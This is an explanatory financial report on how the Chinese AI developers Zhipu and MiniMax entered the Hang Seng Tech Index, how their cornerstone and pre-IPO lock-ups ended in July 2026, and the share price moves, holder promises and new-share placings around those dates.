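Zhipu and MiniMax joined the Hang Seng Tech Index on 8 June 2026, a month before the first lock-ups ended. Funds that track the index had to buy both stocks while only about 17 million shares of each could trade. Both share prices still fell by about half in the two weeks around 8 June. Zhipu's then doubled in ten days, while MiniMax's barely recovered.

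### Why index funds had to buy

The Hang Seng Tech Index follows the share prices of 30 technology companies listed in Hong Kong. A tracking fund promises its investors the same return as the index, and the simplest way to deliver it is to own shares in all 30 companies in the same proportions as the index. When a company joins, the fund has to buy its shares, whatever its manager thinks of the price.

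Hang Seng Indexes announced on 22 May that Zhipu and MiniMax would replace two software companies, Kingdee and Kingsoft, in the Hang Seng Tech Index, according to The Standard's *Hang Seng Index constituents to increase by three*. *China AI firms Zhipu, MiniMax to join Hong Kong’s Hang Seng Tech* (Zhang and Arcibal, 2026) reported that investors had complained the index was missing the AI boom. To match the index exactly, a fund had to own the new shares by the close on Friday 5 June.

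A company's weight is its part of the index's total value. The index adjusts weights for free float and caps each company at 8%, as HKEX (2020) explained. Hang Seng Indexes' *Index Methodology* (2024) gives the formula for a related index, which in essence values each company at

price × issued shares × free-float factor × capping factor.

Both factors lie between 0 and 1. The free-float factor excludes shares that are not available to trade, and the capping factor reduces the weight of any company that would otherwise exceed the cap.

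Zhipu's initial index weight was 0.53% and MiniMax's was 0.36%, according to *Hong Kong tech gauge welcomes MiniMax, Zhipu in AI milestone amid slump* (Wu, 2026). If the index had counted all of Zhipu's H shares and MiniMax's Class A shares, the weights would have been about 6% and 4%. The lock-ups therefore limited index buying as well as the supply of shares.

Morgan Stanley estimated in April that the two companies could eventually make up 5% to 7% of the index, which would lead funds to buy US$1.25 billion to US$1.75 billion of their shares. GMT Eight's *AI Leaders Zhipu and MiniMax Set to Reshape Hang Seng Tech* (2026) presented this range as their weight on joining, but they joined at a combined 0.89%. The range makes more sense as a forecast for after the lock-ups expire, since counting the shares due for release in July would have given a combined weight of about 4.7% at May prices.

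The investment bank CICC gave a lower estimate of the initial buying. The table uses its figures from AASTOCKS's *CICC* (2026), with share counts calculated at mid-May prices.

| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight on joining | 0.53% | 0.36% |
| Estimated fund buying | US$280 million | US$190 million |
| Shares that would buy | about 2.0 million | about 1.8 million |
| Part of tradable shares | about 11% | about 11% |
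| Days of average trading | 1.2 | 0.9 |

CICC assumed that tracking funds held about US$52 billion, while Morgan Stanley's estimate implies US$25 billion. At US$25 billion, the funds needed only about 5% of the tradable shares. Under either estimate, the funds would keep their shares off the market while the companies stayed in the index, though index funds often lend shares to short sellers.

The purchases came to only about one ordinary day's trading in each company. The funds had far more trouble selling shares in the two companies that left the index. CICC expected those sales to equal 9.7 days of trading in Kingsoft and 7.6 days in Kingdee.

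Index funds were "forced to buy", as Hong Hao, chief investment officer at Lotus Asset Management, told Wu they would be, but their buying did not support the prices. On 5 June, the last day for funds to buy before the change, Zhipu fell 9% and MiniMax 17%, according to TMTPost's *智谱与MiniMax回A遭遇“七月围城”* (2026). On 8 June, Zhipu rose 1.3% and MiniMax fell another 8.4%. Analysts had been predicting the change since April, so some traders had probably bought earlier to sell to the funds.

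The end of the lock-ups would lead to more index buying, possibly after a delay. Once the free-float factor includes the released shares, funds need to own the same fraction of them. On CICC's figures, that means up to 16 million more MiniMax shares and 3 million more Zhipu shares. In the related index, Hang Seng Indexes normally updates the factor once a quarter, but does so earlier if a company's float differs substantially from the one in use. If the Tech Index followed the normal timetable, a cornerstone investor could sell in July, but the funds would not have to buy until early September.

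### Mainland investors could buy only Zhipu

Mainland investors became a second group of new buyers for Zhipu on 8 June, when it joined both the index and Stock Connect. MiniMax did not join Stock Connect until 6 August, according to Caixin's *MiniMax Shares Surge After Joining Hong Kong Stock Connect* (2026). In May, GMT Eight had correctly given that as MiniMax's earliest date and explained that companies whose founders have extra votes must meet stricter conditions.

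Mainland investors therefore had a month to buy Zhipu through the link before its lock-up expired, but could not buy MiniMax that way until after its own expiry. By 1 September they held 9.74% of MiniMax, according to The Standard's *Minimax stock outpaces tech giants as top Southbound capital pick*. That is more shares than the company's entire free float before July, although buyers were paying much less per share by August.

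Because MiniMax joined so late, the 57 million shares with a lock-up tied to Stock Connect stayed locked past the July release, until about 2 September.

### The price record

MiniMax's shares peaked near HK$1,330 earlier in the year and had fallen almost 40% from that peak by mid-May, while Zhipu's were still rising. The table gives closing prices unless otherwise noted. The 30 June prices are calculated from the falls on the next trading day.

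| 2026 | Zhipu (HK$) | MiniMax (HK$) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 January | about 159 | about 345 |
| 14 May | about 1,115 | about 825 |
| 29 May | 1,993 (high during the day) | 840 |
| 5 June | 1,297 | 553 |
| 8 June | 1,314 | 506 |
| 12 June | 1,097 | 396 |
| 22 June | above 2,240 (during the day) | – |
| 30 June | about 2,110 | about 420 |
| 2 July | 1,754 | 356.80 |
| Last day of lock-up (7 and 8 July) | about 1,615 | about 362.50 |

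Zhipu's shares gained 84% in May. TMTPost reported that trades worth about HK$31 billion had added nearly HK$400 billion to the company's market value, with only 11.89% of the shares changing hands. That percentage understates how heavily the stock traded. It is consistent with the trading value only if it refers to Zhipu's H shares, in which case about 26 million shares changed hands, one and a half times the number available to trade.

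Most of Zhipu's May rise came after the middle of the month, around the time of the index announcement. But the same news applied to MiniMax, and its shares rose only from about HK$825 to HK$840. CICC estimated index buying in Zhipu at about HK$2.2 billion, just 7% of that month's trading. Index buying may have added to Zhipu's rise, but it was probably not the main cause.

Journalists and analysts offered several causes for each of the large moves that followed.

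| Move | Reported causes |
| --- | --- |
| 29 May to 12 June: Zhipu down 45% from its high, MiniMax down 53% | approaching expiry; Shanghai listing plans; SpaceX's listing; global fall in technology shares |
| 12 to 22 June: Zhipu doubles | release of its GLM-5.2 model; withdrawal of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 |
| 2 July: Zhipu down 17%, MiniMax down 15% | approaching expiry; Meta's plan to sell computing capacity; investors returning to Tencent and Alibaba |

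### The fall to 12 June

Zhipu's shares fell from a high on 29 May, according to Caixin's *解禁期临近 智谱、MiniMax两周时间股价接近腰斩* (2026). MiniMax had lost 34% by 5 June, about two-thirds of its eventual fall, so whatever started the selling must have happened early.

The Shanghai listing plans best fit the timing of the price falls. On 29 May, MiniMax signed an agreement to prepare for a mainland listing, and the regulator made it public the next day, China Daily reported. Zhipu announced its plan on the evening of 1 June. It is less clear why the news would have lowered the prices. New shares would dilute existing holders, but they would also raise money the companies needed, and TMTPost noted that investors expected higher valuations on the mainland.

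The global sell-off contributed to MiniMax's fall on Friday 5 June, when South Korea's main index fell 5.5%. TMTPost partly blamed strong US jobs figures, which made investors less confident of interest-rate cuts. The US publishes those figures in the evening, Hong Kong time, after the local market has closed, so they can help explain MiniMax's fall on Monday 8 June but not the larger one on Friday.

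SpaceX went public on 12 June. A 4 June report by the brokerage SPDB International, listed by Caixin Global, described money moving towards very large new listings. Investors who wanted cash for SpaceX would have sold other shares beforehand, so the timing is plausible. But they could have sold any technology share, and the Hang Seng Tech Index lost only 8.4% in the month to 12 June. The index's smaller loss also limits how much of the fall the wider market can explain, although the same amount of selling may move the price of a share with a tiny float much further.

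MiniMax released a new model around 1 June at sharply higher prices, according to a Caixin headline, but its shares fell by a third that week.

Investors had known the lock-up dates since January, so the dates alone cannot explain why they started selling at the end of May. They may have paid more attention to them as July approached. TMTPost counted six Hong Kong technology companies with large lock-ups ending between late June and July, and put the total value of Hong Kong shares coming out of lock-up in 2026 at a record HK$1.55 trillion. MiniMax also fell more than Zhipu, by 53% compared with 45%, as its larger release would suggest. But the difference is small, and Zhipu's fall is measured from an intraday high while MiniMax's is measured from a closing price.

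### Zhipu passes HK$1 trillion

Zhipu's shares more than doubled from their 12 June close, and its market value passed HK$1 trillion on the morning of 22 June. Feng (2026), in *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release*, linked the rise to Zhipu's new model, GLM-5.2. The model had ranked second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for building web pages on Code Arena, a ranking of AI models' programming ability.

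Another reason, according to *Zhipu share sale* (Dina, 2026), was the gap Fable 5 left when it became unavailable. The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models on 12 June, according to "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (Lawfare, October 2026). Zhipu's rise began on the next trading day. A Chinese developer with a strong programming model could expect new customers if the leading American model suddenly became unavailable.

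This rise is hard to explain if fear of the expiry was driving Zhipu's price. If that fear had caused the fall in early June, it should have been stronger by 22 June, with only about two weeks left. Good news evidently outweighed it. The small float may have made the rise larger, and mainland investors could now add to the demand, but neither explains its timing.

MiniMax shares ended June only about 6% above their 12 June close. They fell 16% on 23 June during a wider drop in Hong Kong shares, according to a headline on the financial site Now Finance.

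On 24 June, The Business Times' *Zhipu said to weigh multibillion-dollar share sale in Hong Kong* (2026) reported that Zhipu might issue new shares, and Now Finance added that the sale could come as early as July. Investors had to consider new supply beyond the shares due for release from lock-up. The share price did not collapse after the report and was still about HK$2,110 at the end of June.

### The falls of early July

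Hong Kong's market was closed for a public holiday on 1 July, so the falls on 2 July reflect two days of news, including a report that Meta planned to sell computing capacity and access to AI models. A researcher whom 李 interviewed took the plan as a sign of surplus capacity and bad news for AI shares. The investment chief of Blue Water Capital thought it mattered more for chip makers and expected little effect on model developers. A surplus might help Zhipu and MiniMax, which spend heavily on computing, though Meta would compete with them in selling access to models.

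Shares in Tencent, Alibaba and other large internet companies had been recovering since 26 June. A strategist at Everbright Securities International told 李 that they were drawing money away from AI shares. Zhipu's tradable shares were worth only about HK$30 billion, compared with nearly HK$3.9 trillion for all of Tencent, so a shift of money too small to notice at Tencent could have moved Zhipu's price a lot.

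Anthropic's withdrawn models also returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare. None of the analysts in 李's article mentioned this, but if the models' absence had helped Zhipu in June, their return was a reason to sell Zhipu shares. It explains less well why MiniMax fell almost as much on the same day, since MiniMax had gained so little from the models' absence.

After another round of selling on 6 July, Zhipu ended its lock-up 8% below its 2 July close. MiniMax ended about 2% higher, despite having a far larger release of shares ahead of it. These moves do not fit well with the view of Blue Water's investment chief, who considered the coming expiry the biggest problem for both companies, and especially for MiniMax.

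### Should the expiry already have been in the price?

Suppose MiniMax's shares trade at HK$500 a month before the expiry, and everyone expects them to trade at HK$400 the day after. Owners would want to sell immediately, but buyers would offer only about HK$400 plus whatever they could earn by lending the share in the meantime. At May's borrowing rate of 39% a year, lending a HK$400 share for a month earns about HK$13. The price should therefore drop to roughly HK$413 at once, leaving very little of the fall for the expiry itself.

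The argument that prices should have reflected the July expiry from the first day of trading assumes that investors expected the fall and could act on it. Sceptics had few ways to bet against either company, and HKEX did not introduce options on them until August 2026.

Investors also had a much clearer idea of when the lock-up would expire than of how much selling would follow. Published counts of the MiniMax shares due to be released differed widely, and nobody could know how many holders would sell. Any hint about their intentions could move the price in either direction, before or after the expiry.

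If investors slowly came to take the release seriously, share prices should therefore fall gradually over several months. MiniMax's share price fits this pattern, having fallen 73% from its peak to the last day of the lock-up. It could also have fallen this way because investors lost confidence in MiniMax's business, and prices alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations. The case that the expiry was already reflected in the price is weaker for Zhipu, because its shares had risen since the warnings about July appeared in mid-May.

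## What happened when the lock-ups ended

Zhipu's shares rose 13% on 8 July 2026, the first day its cornerstone investors could sell. MiniMax's shares fell 18% on 9 July, when its cornerstone investors and many older shareholders became free to sell. These moves suggest that the market could absorb Zhipu's small release but not MiniMax's much larger one. Zhipu's gain may have had little to do with its own expiry, however, because MiniMax's shares also rose nearly 12% on 8 July, while its lock-up was still in force.

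### Zhipu on 8 July

Zhipu's shares had just lost more than 30% in ten trading days, according to Shanghai Securities News' *“大模型双雄”领头 港股迎解禁高峰* (2026), including 14.6% on Monday 6 July. They closed at HK$1,610 on 7 July.

The next morning Zhipu's shares opened 2.9% lower and at one point were down almost 10%, as 鲍 reported. By 10:07, 37 minutes after the market opened, they were up more than 10% on turnover of over HK$6 billion, according to the Yicai bulletin *智谱涨超10%* (第一财经, 2026). That turnover was more than three times the daily average in CICC's earlier figures, and equal to about 3.6 million shares, or a fifth of all those that could trade before the release.

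Zhipu's share price peaked at HK$1,918 and closed at HK$1,825, up 13.35%, according to Caixin. The company immediately launched a sale of new shares at a discount to that close.

### MiniMax on 9 July

MiniMax's shares jumped on 8 July, the day before its lock-up expired. They rose by as much as 20%, to HK$389.80, according to *解禁前日股价拉升！MiniMax一度涨逾20% 超八成股东表态长期持有* (2026), an article on the financial site Eastmoney (东方财富网). They closed at HK$362.60. The jump coincided with reports that most of its big shareholders meant to keep their shares, favourable research from several banks, and news that it was developing a larger model.

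Before trading began on 9 July, someone had placed an order to sell 897,000 MiniMax shares, China Fund News reported in *AI大模型龙头公司，解禁当日宽幅震荡，一度跌超20%* (2026). Even so, the shares opened less than 1% lower and climbed to about HK$397. They then fell as low as HK$283.80 and closed at HK$297.40, according to Caixin's *逾48%股本解禁流通 MiniMax解禁首日股价下跌18%* (2026). Reports of a 20% fall date from the afternoon, before the shares recovered slightly by the close.

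| | Zhipu, 8 July | MiniMax, 9 July |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Previous close | HK$1,610 | HK$362.60 |
| Open | about HK$1,563 (−2.9%) | HK$359.80 (−0.8%) |
| Low | about HK$1,450 (nearly −10%) | HK$283.80 (−21.7%) |
| High | HK$1,918 (+19.1%) | about HK$397 (+9.6%) |
| Close | HK$1,825 (+13.4%) | HK$297.40 (−18.0%) |
| Market value at close | HK$813.7 billion | HK$93.3 billion |

By mid-afternoon, investors had traded 14.5 million MiniMax shares worth HK$4.9 billion, more than on the company's first day of trading in January. On the whole of 8 July, they had traded only 3.4 million. These figures come from 金融界's *解禁首日雪崩！MINIMAX-W盘中大跌近20%* (2026), on the financial site JRJ. They imply an average price of about HK$337, so much of the trading came before the worst of the fall. The volume equalled 85% of the shares that could be traded before the lock-up ended, but less than a tenth of those that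 could be traded afterwards.

The fall looks smaller when measured from MiniMax's earlier close on 7 July, which must have been about HK$324. From there, the shares lost roughly 8% over the two days. By 13 July they had dropped another 25%, to HK$222.60, but the company had announced a large fundraising on 10 July, so those later losses cannot all be attributed to the lock-up expiry.

### What the holders had promised

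On the evening before Zhipu's share release, National Business Daily's *智谱今日迎来首次限售股解禁* (每日经济新闻, 2026) cited people familiar with the matter as saying that investors with nearly 70% of the released shares would keep them. Another China Fund News article, *智谱突然大涨15%* (中国基金报, 2026), names four of these investors: JSC, the fund managers WT Asset Management and Optimas Capital, and Luster LightTech.

JSC's promise mattered most because it owned 12.0 million of the 25.7 million released shares. China Fund News reports that the main state investors behind JSC's fund include Beijing's AI industry fund, an energy fund, an information industry fund and a partnership in the city's Zhongguancun technology district. Public money was therefore behind Zhipu's largest cornerstone, though it came from Beijing rather than Ningbo. JSC said it was willing to go on holding. The other three said the same, and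 that any later reductions in their holdings would be orderly. As reported, the promises have no end date and no penalty, so they did not amount to a new lock-up. An investor that sold half its shares slowly in August would arguably have kept its promise.

News reports on 8 July said that over 80% of MiniMax's pre-IPO and cornerstone shareholders were optimistic about the company and would continue to hold. This could mean 80% of the shareholders or 80% of their shares. The reports name Aspex, Boyu, IDG, Janchor and Martis Fund among the cornerstone investors. They also name the state-backed China Life Investment and Xuhui Capital, and early shareholders including Alibaba and miHoYo.

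Together with Alibaba, the five named cornerstones put in US$165 million of the US$350 million, or 47%, so the lists do not support a claim that holders of 80% of the cornerstone shares had promised to stay invested. The lists may be incomplete, but the largest cornerstone, ADIA, is not on them.

Southern Metropolis Daily's *MiniMax港股承压，创始人称不再领薪酬，拿出股份激励* (2026) argued that most of the holders who spoke up were not part of the July release, and that those who could sell were under no obligation. This is probably only half right. According to 财新网, the release excluded older shares held by the Pathfinder SIIs, miHoYo and IDG. Those shares would then belong to the group whose lock-up was tied to Stock Connect, which had only 57 million shares. miHoYo and IDG held 25.8 million of these, which leaves too few to include Alibaba's 38.2 million older shares. Alibaba, by far the largest of the named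 holders, was therefore probably free to sell on 9 July.

The promises changed the number of shares that investors could expect to reach the market. The table is based on the assumption that every holder who promised to keep their shares did so.

| | Zhipu | MiniMax, if 80% of released shares stayed | MiniMax, named holders with known stakes only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Released shares | 25.7 million | about 153.5 million | about 153.5 million |
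| Covered by a promise | about 18 million | about 123 million | about 46 million |
| Growth in tradable shares, excluding promised ones | just under 1.5 times | 2.8 times | about 7 times |

In the middle case of Hong and colleagues' dot-com calculation, a 1.5-fold increase in tradable shares lowers the price by 5%, so anyone who believed what Zhipu's investors said had little reason to fear the extra supply. MiniMax's tradable shares would have nearly tripled even on the most generous reading of its promises, and in the same case the price would fall by between 30% and 51%.

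MiniMax's founders had voluntarily set a 12-month lock-up, twice the customary length, according to *暴跌超21%，AI巨头突然大跳水，发生了什么？* (2026), from the financial outlet Brokerage China (券商中国). Some accounts call this a 12-month extension. If the 12 months ran from the listing, the commitment added nothing, because Chapter 18C already barred the founders from selling until January 2027. Even an extension beyond that date would not have reduced the number of shares released from lock-up in July 2026.

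After the fall, MiniMax's chief executive, Yan Junjie, said he would take no pay until the company achieved artificial general intelligence, Shen (2026) reported on 10 July in *MiniMax CEO gives up salary as stock plunges 80% from peak*. His 2025 pay was only US$241,000. He also pledged shares equal to 4% of the company to staff over four years and another 1% to a fund for open-source software, together worth about HK$4.7 billion at the 9 July close.

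### Who sold on 9 July

Brokers' trading records provide some evidence. On 9 July, Morgan Stanley sold 2.52 million more MiniMax shares than it bought, by far the largest net sale of any broker, according to the Securities Times (证券时报) article *MiniMax三天重挫近40%，跌破上市开盘价！原因是* (2026).

| Broker | Net sales of MiniMax shares on 9 July |
| --- | --- |
| Morgan Stanley | 2,521,600 |
| CLSA | 526,000 |
| CICC Hong Kong | 469,500 |
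| Haitong International | 323,600 |
| Goldman Sachs Asia | 252,300 |
| **Total** | **4,093,000** |

Shortly before the expiry, several early shareholders had moved their shares into accounts at Morgan Stanley. They included XEP-1 Holdings and either Nexus Vector or Charoen Pokphand Robot. Other pre-IPO investors had deposited shares with UBS, HSBC, Haitong and several more firms. Yuan Mei, a research director at a Shenzhen data company, told 证券时报 that the pattern of brokers suggested the sellers were mainly cornerstone and pre-IPO investors.

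She is probably right about at least some of the selling, since a holder has to place shares with a broker before selling them on the exchange. But holders may also deposit shares to lend or pledge them. Morgan Stanley has many other clients, including funds that sell short. Some of the net selling may have been Morgan Stanley's own, because a bank that has issued call warrants needs fewer shares to hedge them when the price falls.

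The broker records do not link any sale to a holder that had promised to stay, and the early shareholders known to have used Morgan Stanley are not among those named in the promises. Shareholding disclosures help little, because Hong Kong generally requires them only from holders of at least 5%. ADIA's cornerstone shares were about 1% of MiniMax, so it could have sold all of them without a filing unless it owned many more. JSC's stake in Zhipu is large enough to require disclosure, but the rules do not cover an insider's trades that change a holding by less than one percentage point (Goergen, Mazouz and Yin, 2010). For JSC, one percentage point is about 2.2 million shares, worth some HK$4 billion at the 8 July close.

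Whoever the sellers were, the five brokers' net sales came to less than 3% of the released shares, but MiniMax still lost HK$20 billion of market value.

### Why the two shares moved in opposite directions

Most commentators pointed to MiniMax's much larger release of shares and to the type of holder. At Zhipu only the cornerstones could sell, and the largest of them had state backing. MiniMax's release also included venture capital and other financial investors, who have stronger reasons to sell and fewer constraints, as Yicai explained in *MiniMax解禁首日大跌20%，市值跌破千亿港元* (2026). CICC estimated that financial investors held more than a third of the released shares, and Shanghai Securities News cited an estimate of nearly half.

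The type of investor seems to have mattered more than the size of the gain in decisions to sell. A venture capital fund eventually has to return cash to its clients, while a Beijing industrial fund can wait. At the 8 July close, MiniMax's pre-IPO investors had between three and 27 times what they had paid, depending on when they invested, and a strategist at Everbright Securities International argued that holders are keener to sell after a big rise. But most of Zhipu's cornerstones said they would stay, even though they had almost 14 times their money, compared with 2.2 times for MiniMax's.

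The timing of the promises also contributed to the contrast. Zhipu's came out after the market closed on 7 July, so investors could first trade on them the next day, when its cornerstones could also first sell. MiniMax's came out on 8 July, a day before its lock-up expired. Each share rose 12% or 13% in the first session in which investors could react. The Hang Seng Tech Index was also up about 2% that morning.

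Zhipu's shares rose 13% on 8 July, when its lock-up expired. MiniMax, which was in the same business and had not yet had any of its locked shares released, rose nearly as much. Zhipu's release therefore had no visible effect on its share price in either direction, and the gain is not evidence that investors welcomed the extra supply.

Zhipu and MiniMax shares often moved together in July. Both fell heavily on 2 July, and both were down about 12% at midday on 10 July, according to Southern Metropolis Daily. On 9 July, however, 金融界 noted that Zhipu held up relatively well while MiniMax sank. Something specific to MiniMax probably affected its shares that day. This isn't conclusive, because the two had also diverged on 6 July, before either lock-up had ended. Chan reported that Zhipu fell 14.6% that day and MiniMax only 3.3%.

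Company news is the main rival explanation. JPMorgan had just raised its target price for Zhipu, and around 9 July it cut its target for MiniMax from HK$400 to HK$300. It argued that MiniMax's M3 model had not given the company stable pricing power and that competition was getting tougher. MiniMax's shares closed that day within HK$3 of the new target. Citi had also cut its MiniMax target on 6 July because of the lukewarm response to M3, but only to HK$533, far above the market price.

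In more favourable news, Bank of America reported that MiniMax's annual recurring revenue had reached US$400 million in April and that the company's managers were confident of at least US$1 billion by the end of the year. Investors had also known about the complaints over M3 since 1 June, when the shares dropped more than 15% on the model's release. JPMorgan's cut to neutral may have made the fall worse, but one bank's rating is unlikely to have caused a fourfold rise in trading.

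Zhipu's sale of new shares may have hurt MiniMax too. The news came out before trading in MiniMax shares opened on 9 July, and MiniMax's six-month ban on issuing shares had ended the day before. Stevan Tam, an associate director at Fulbright Financial, had warned in Chan's article that share sales by the companies could add to selling by existing holders. An investor who saw Zhipu raise money within hours of its expiry could easily have guessed that MiniMax would do the same.

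Yuan emphasised a lack of buyers. Unlike Zhipu, MiniMax had not yet joined Stock Connect, and she described it as being in a "liquidity vacuum". But Zhipu fell 14.6% on 6 July despite its access to mainland money, and MiniMax rose 12% on 8 July without it. By mid-afternoon on 9 July, investors had bought HK$4.9 billion of MiniMax shares, though at lower prices.

MiniMax's share price movements over the two days fit Hong and colleagues' idea that prices fall at an expiry because optimists had expected insiders to keep their shares. The shares jumped on reports that holders would keep their stakes, rose further for part of the next morning, and then fell as trading volume grew. The release is therefore the most convincing single cause of the fall on 9 July. It is impossible to tell how much of the fall was due to the number of shares released and how much to the kind of holder, because MiniMax's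 release was both larger and more weighted towards financial investors.

### Other expiries in Hong Kong

Zhipu and MiniMax were part of a wave of lock-up expiries that followed Hong Kong's IPO boom. In June, Zhang's *How to ride out Hong Kong's US$274 billion lock-up expiry wave* put the total for the following 12 months at US$274 billion. Shanghai Securities News put the total for the second half of 2026 at HK$873.1 billion, up 168% from a year earlier.

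Estimates for July alone vary.

| Source | Value of shares released in July 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Wind data in Shanghai Securities News | over HK$201 billion |
| Caixin's *Zhipu Shares Jump After Lockup Expiry as Investors Signal Support* (2026) | about HK$240 billion |
| SPDB International, in 券商中国 | about HK$300 billion |

These totals depend on the share prices used and probably on which holders each source counted. The two AI developers' releases were worth about HK$100 billion, between a third and a half of the month's total.

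The chip designer Iluvatar CoreX released 10.9 million cornerstone shares on the same day as Zhipu. According to Caixin, they made up 4.28% of the company, a proportion similar to Zhipu's. Biren, another AI chip company, also had an expiry in July. On 9 July, five companies released shares worth more than HK$60 billion, including HK$52.8 billion of MiniMax shares. The chip maker GigaDevice followed on 13 July with 14.4 million shares, after its Hong Kong stock had risen 377% since listing.

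Earlier cases show that share prices can fall when a lock-up ends, even if only cornerstone investors become free to sell. The Standard's *Lock up expiries drag down shares of listed Hong Kong companies* describes three expiries that lowered share prices around the same time.

| Company | Who became free to sell | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TransThera Sciences (drugs) | cornerstone investors | about 17% |
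| Shenzhen Dobot (robots) | pre-IPO investors | up to 16.3% |
| Zhejiang Sanhua (machinery parts) | cornerstone investors | more than 6% |

The release of TransThera's cornerstone shares apparently hurt its share price as much as the release of pre-IPO investors' shares hurt Dobot's, which is evidence against any rule that cornerstone releases are harmless. But The Standard chose these companies because their shares had fallen, so the table doesn't show how often a lock-up expires without a large fall in the share price.

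The effect on the whole market seems to depend more on how much money is available. In June 2025, lock-ups expired on HK$123.5 billion of Hong Kong shares, and the Hang Seng Index still rose that month, helped by falling interest rates and money from abroad. A release of similar size in December 2025, when money was tighter, coincided with a weak market. SPDB International, as reported by 券商中国, argued from this comparison that the supply of cash determines how much damage a wave of expiries does. An EY spokesman expected sales to be much smaller than the headline totals, because controlling shareholders, state bodies and long-term investors own most of the shares.

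### Studies of lock-up expiry

The best-known study, *The Expiration of IPO Share Lockups* (Field and Hanka, 2001), examined 1,948 US lock-up agreements, which typically kept insiders from selling for 180 days. Over the three days around the expiry, the average abnormal return, which is a share's return minus what it would normally have earned over those days, was −1.5%. Trading volume rose by an average of 40% and stayed higher.

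Both effects were much larger at companies with venture capital backing, and venture capitalists sold more aggressively than executives and other shareholders. This supports the view that the type of holder mattered at MiniMax, but it doesn't explain the size of the fall. A 1.5% drop would have cut MiniMax's market value by about HK$1.7 billion, less than a tenth of what it lost on 9 July.

Field and Hanka found that traders could not normally profit from the predictable fall at a lock-up expiry by selling beforehand and buying back afterwards, as they explained in CNNMoney's *Be wary of IPO lockup end* (2000). A trader sells at the bid, the price buyers offer, and buys back at the higher ask, the price sellers want. The gap between the two was bigger than the average dip, even before commissions. Field was more surprised by the people who bought just before an expiry, since the date is in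 the prospectus and they could have waited.

Later American results are weaker. Among companies that listed between 2000 and 2020, prices fell by about 0.9% on average in the five days before the expiry and did not fall significantly on the day. In mainland China, where a reform gradually allowed trading in large blocks of previously untradable shares, the average abnormal return was about −14% over 141 days, and most of the loss came before the shares were released. MiniMax's long slide before July looks more like the Chinese pattern than the brief dip in Field and Hanka's sample.

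Goergen, Mazouz and Yin (2010) studied lock-up expiries in Hong Kong in *Price, volume and spread effects associated with the expiry of lock-in agreements*. They found that trading volume and the gap between bid and ask rose at expiry, but that prices did not change significantly. They thought the gap widened because market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell, feared trading with better-informed insiders.

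The study's main explanation for the steady prices is that one or two non-institutional shareholders control most newly listed Hong Kong companies and choose not to sell. Zhipu's release was somewhat similar, because one investor, JSC, owned almost half of the shares in it and said it would keep them. However, JSC is an institution and does not control the company. MiniMax's case was the reverse of the study's typical one, because its controlling founder could not sell while dozens of institutions could.

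### What two events can establish

Zhipu's gain shows that shares do not always fall on the first day after a lock-up expires. MiniMax's shares fell despite widely reported promises to hold. Both shares were so volatile that neither result can be used to estimate the effect of a typical expiry.

MiniMax shares had fallen by 15% or more on four of the roughly 26 trading days between the start of June and the lock-up expiry, or about one day in seven, even though no shares were coming out of lock-up on those days. The fall on 9 July was slightly larger than any of those four, and analysts had singled out that date months earlier, so coincidence is less likely but still possible.

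Distinguishing Field and Hanka's 1.5% effect from zero with the usual confidence would take roughly 180 expiries if daily returns on shares like these typically vary by about 10 percentage points around their average. The uncertainty in an average over n independent expiries is then 10/√n points, and it has to be no more than about 0.75 points. An 18% effect would take far fewer expiries, but still more than one.

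The Zhipu and MiniMax expiries are not independent observations, because the companies are in the same industry, the expiries were a day apart, and the first could have influenced the second. Zhipu's next lock-up expiry will be a better test of whether the size of the release and the type of holder matter. In January 2027, its pre-IPO investors, including the venture capital firm Legend Capital, will be free to sell about 178 million H shares, roughly four times as many as Zhipu sold in its IPO.

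## New share sales and trading since July

Zhipu and MiniMax both sold new shares within two days of their cornerstone lock-ups ending. Together with MiniMax's convertible bond issue, the sales raised about HK$47.5 billion, four and a half times as much as the two IPOs. The new shares also added to the tradable supply just after the lock-up expiries had increased it, so share prices from 10 July onwards do not show the effect of the expiries alone.

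### How the placings worked

A placing under a general mandate needs no new shareholder vote, so it can be completed within a week. The directors agree on a sale with a bank after the market closes. The bank offers the shares to institutions overnight, and the company signs the agreement before trading resumes. The exchange then approves the new shares for listing, and the buyers pay for them a few days later. Existing shareholders have no right to buy the new shares. Their main protections are the 20% limit on the number of shares and a listing rule that normally bars discounts of 20% or more.

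On the evening of 8 July, Zhipu (Knowledge Atlas Technology) offered new shares at HK$1,588 to HK$1,698 each, 鲍 reported. It sold them at the bottom of that range, raising about HK$2.2 billion less than it would have at the top. Its single placing agent had to look for at least six independent buyers but did not promise to buy any unsold shares. The agent sold all the shares, according to Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Completion of Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026). MiniMax used Morgan Stanley and UBS and offered its shares at a fixed price.

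| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Announced | 9 July | 10 July |
| Completed | 13 July | 14 July |
| New shares | 19.78 million | 35.6 million |
| Price | HK$1,588 | HK$268 |
| Discount to last close | 13.0% | 9.9% |
| Raised, before costs | HK$31.4 billion | HK$9.5 billion |
| Part of the enlarged company | 4.25% | 10.19% |
| Multiple of shares tradable before July | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Part of the general mandate used | 22% | 57% |

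Each company therefore sold more new shares in one night than had been tradable before July. After the placings, about 63 million Zhipu shares (13.5% of the company) and between 201 million and 207 million MiniMax shares (about 58%) could be traded.

The discounts compensated buyers for taking so many shares at once. Zhipu's sale was worth about 17 days of trading and MiniMax's about six, based on the average daily turnover implied by CICC's estimates from before the expiry.

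### Why the sales came so soon

The six-month ban on issuing new shares ended on the same day as the cornerstone lock-up, so neither company could raise money this way until early July. Cao (2026) reported in *Shares soar as Zhipu AI and Iluvatar CoreX launch secondary placements* that the chip designer Iluvatar CoreX, which had listed on the same day as Zhipu, launched a HK$7.1 billion placing on the same day as Zhipu's. Cao described a quick return to the market as an increasingly common strategy for newly listed Chinese technology companies.

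The Business Times reported on 24 June that Zhipu was considering a sale, so the plan predated the 13% rise on 8 July. Zhipu's shareholders had renewed the general mandate on 22 June, and MiniMax's had renewed theirs on 11 June.

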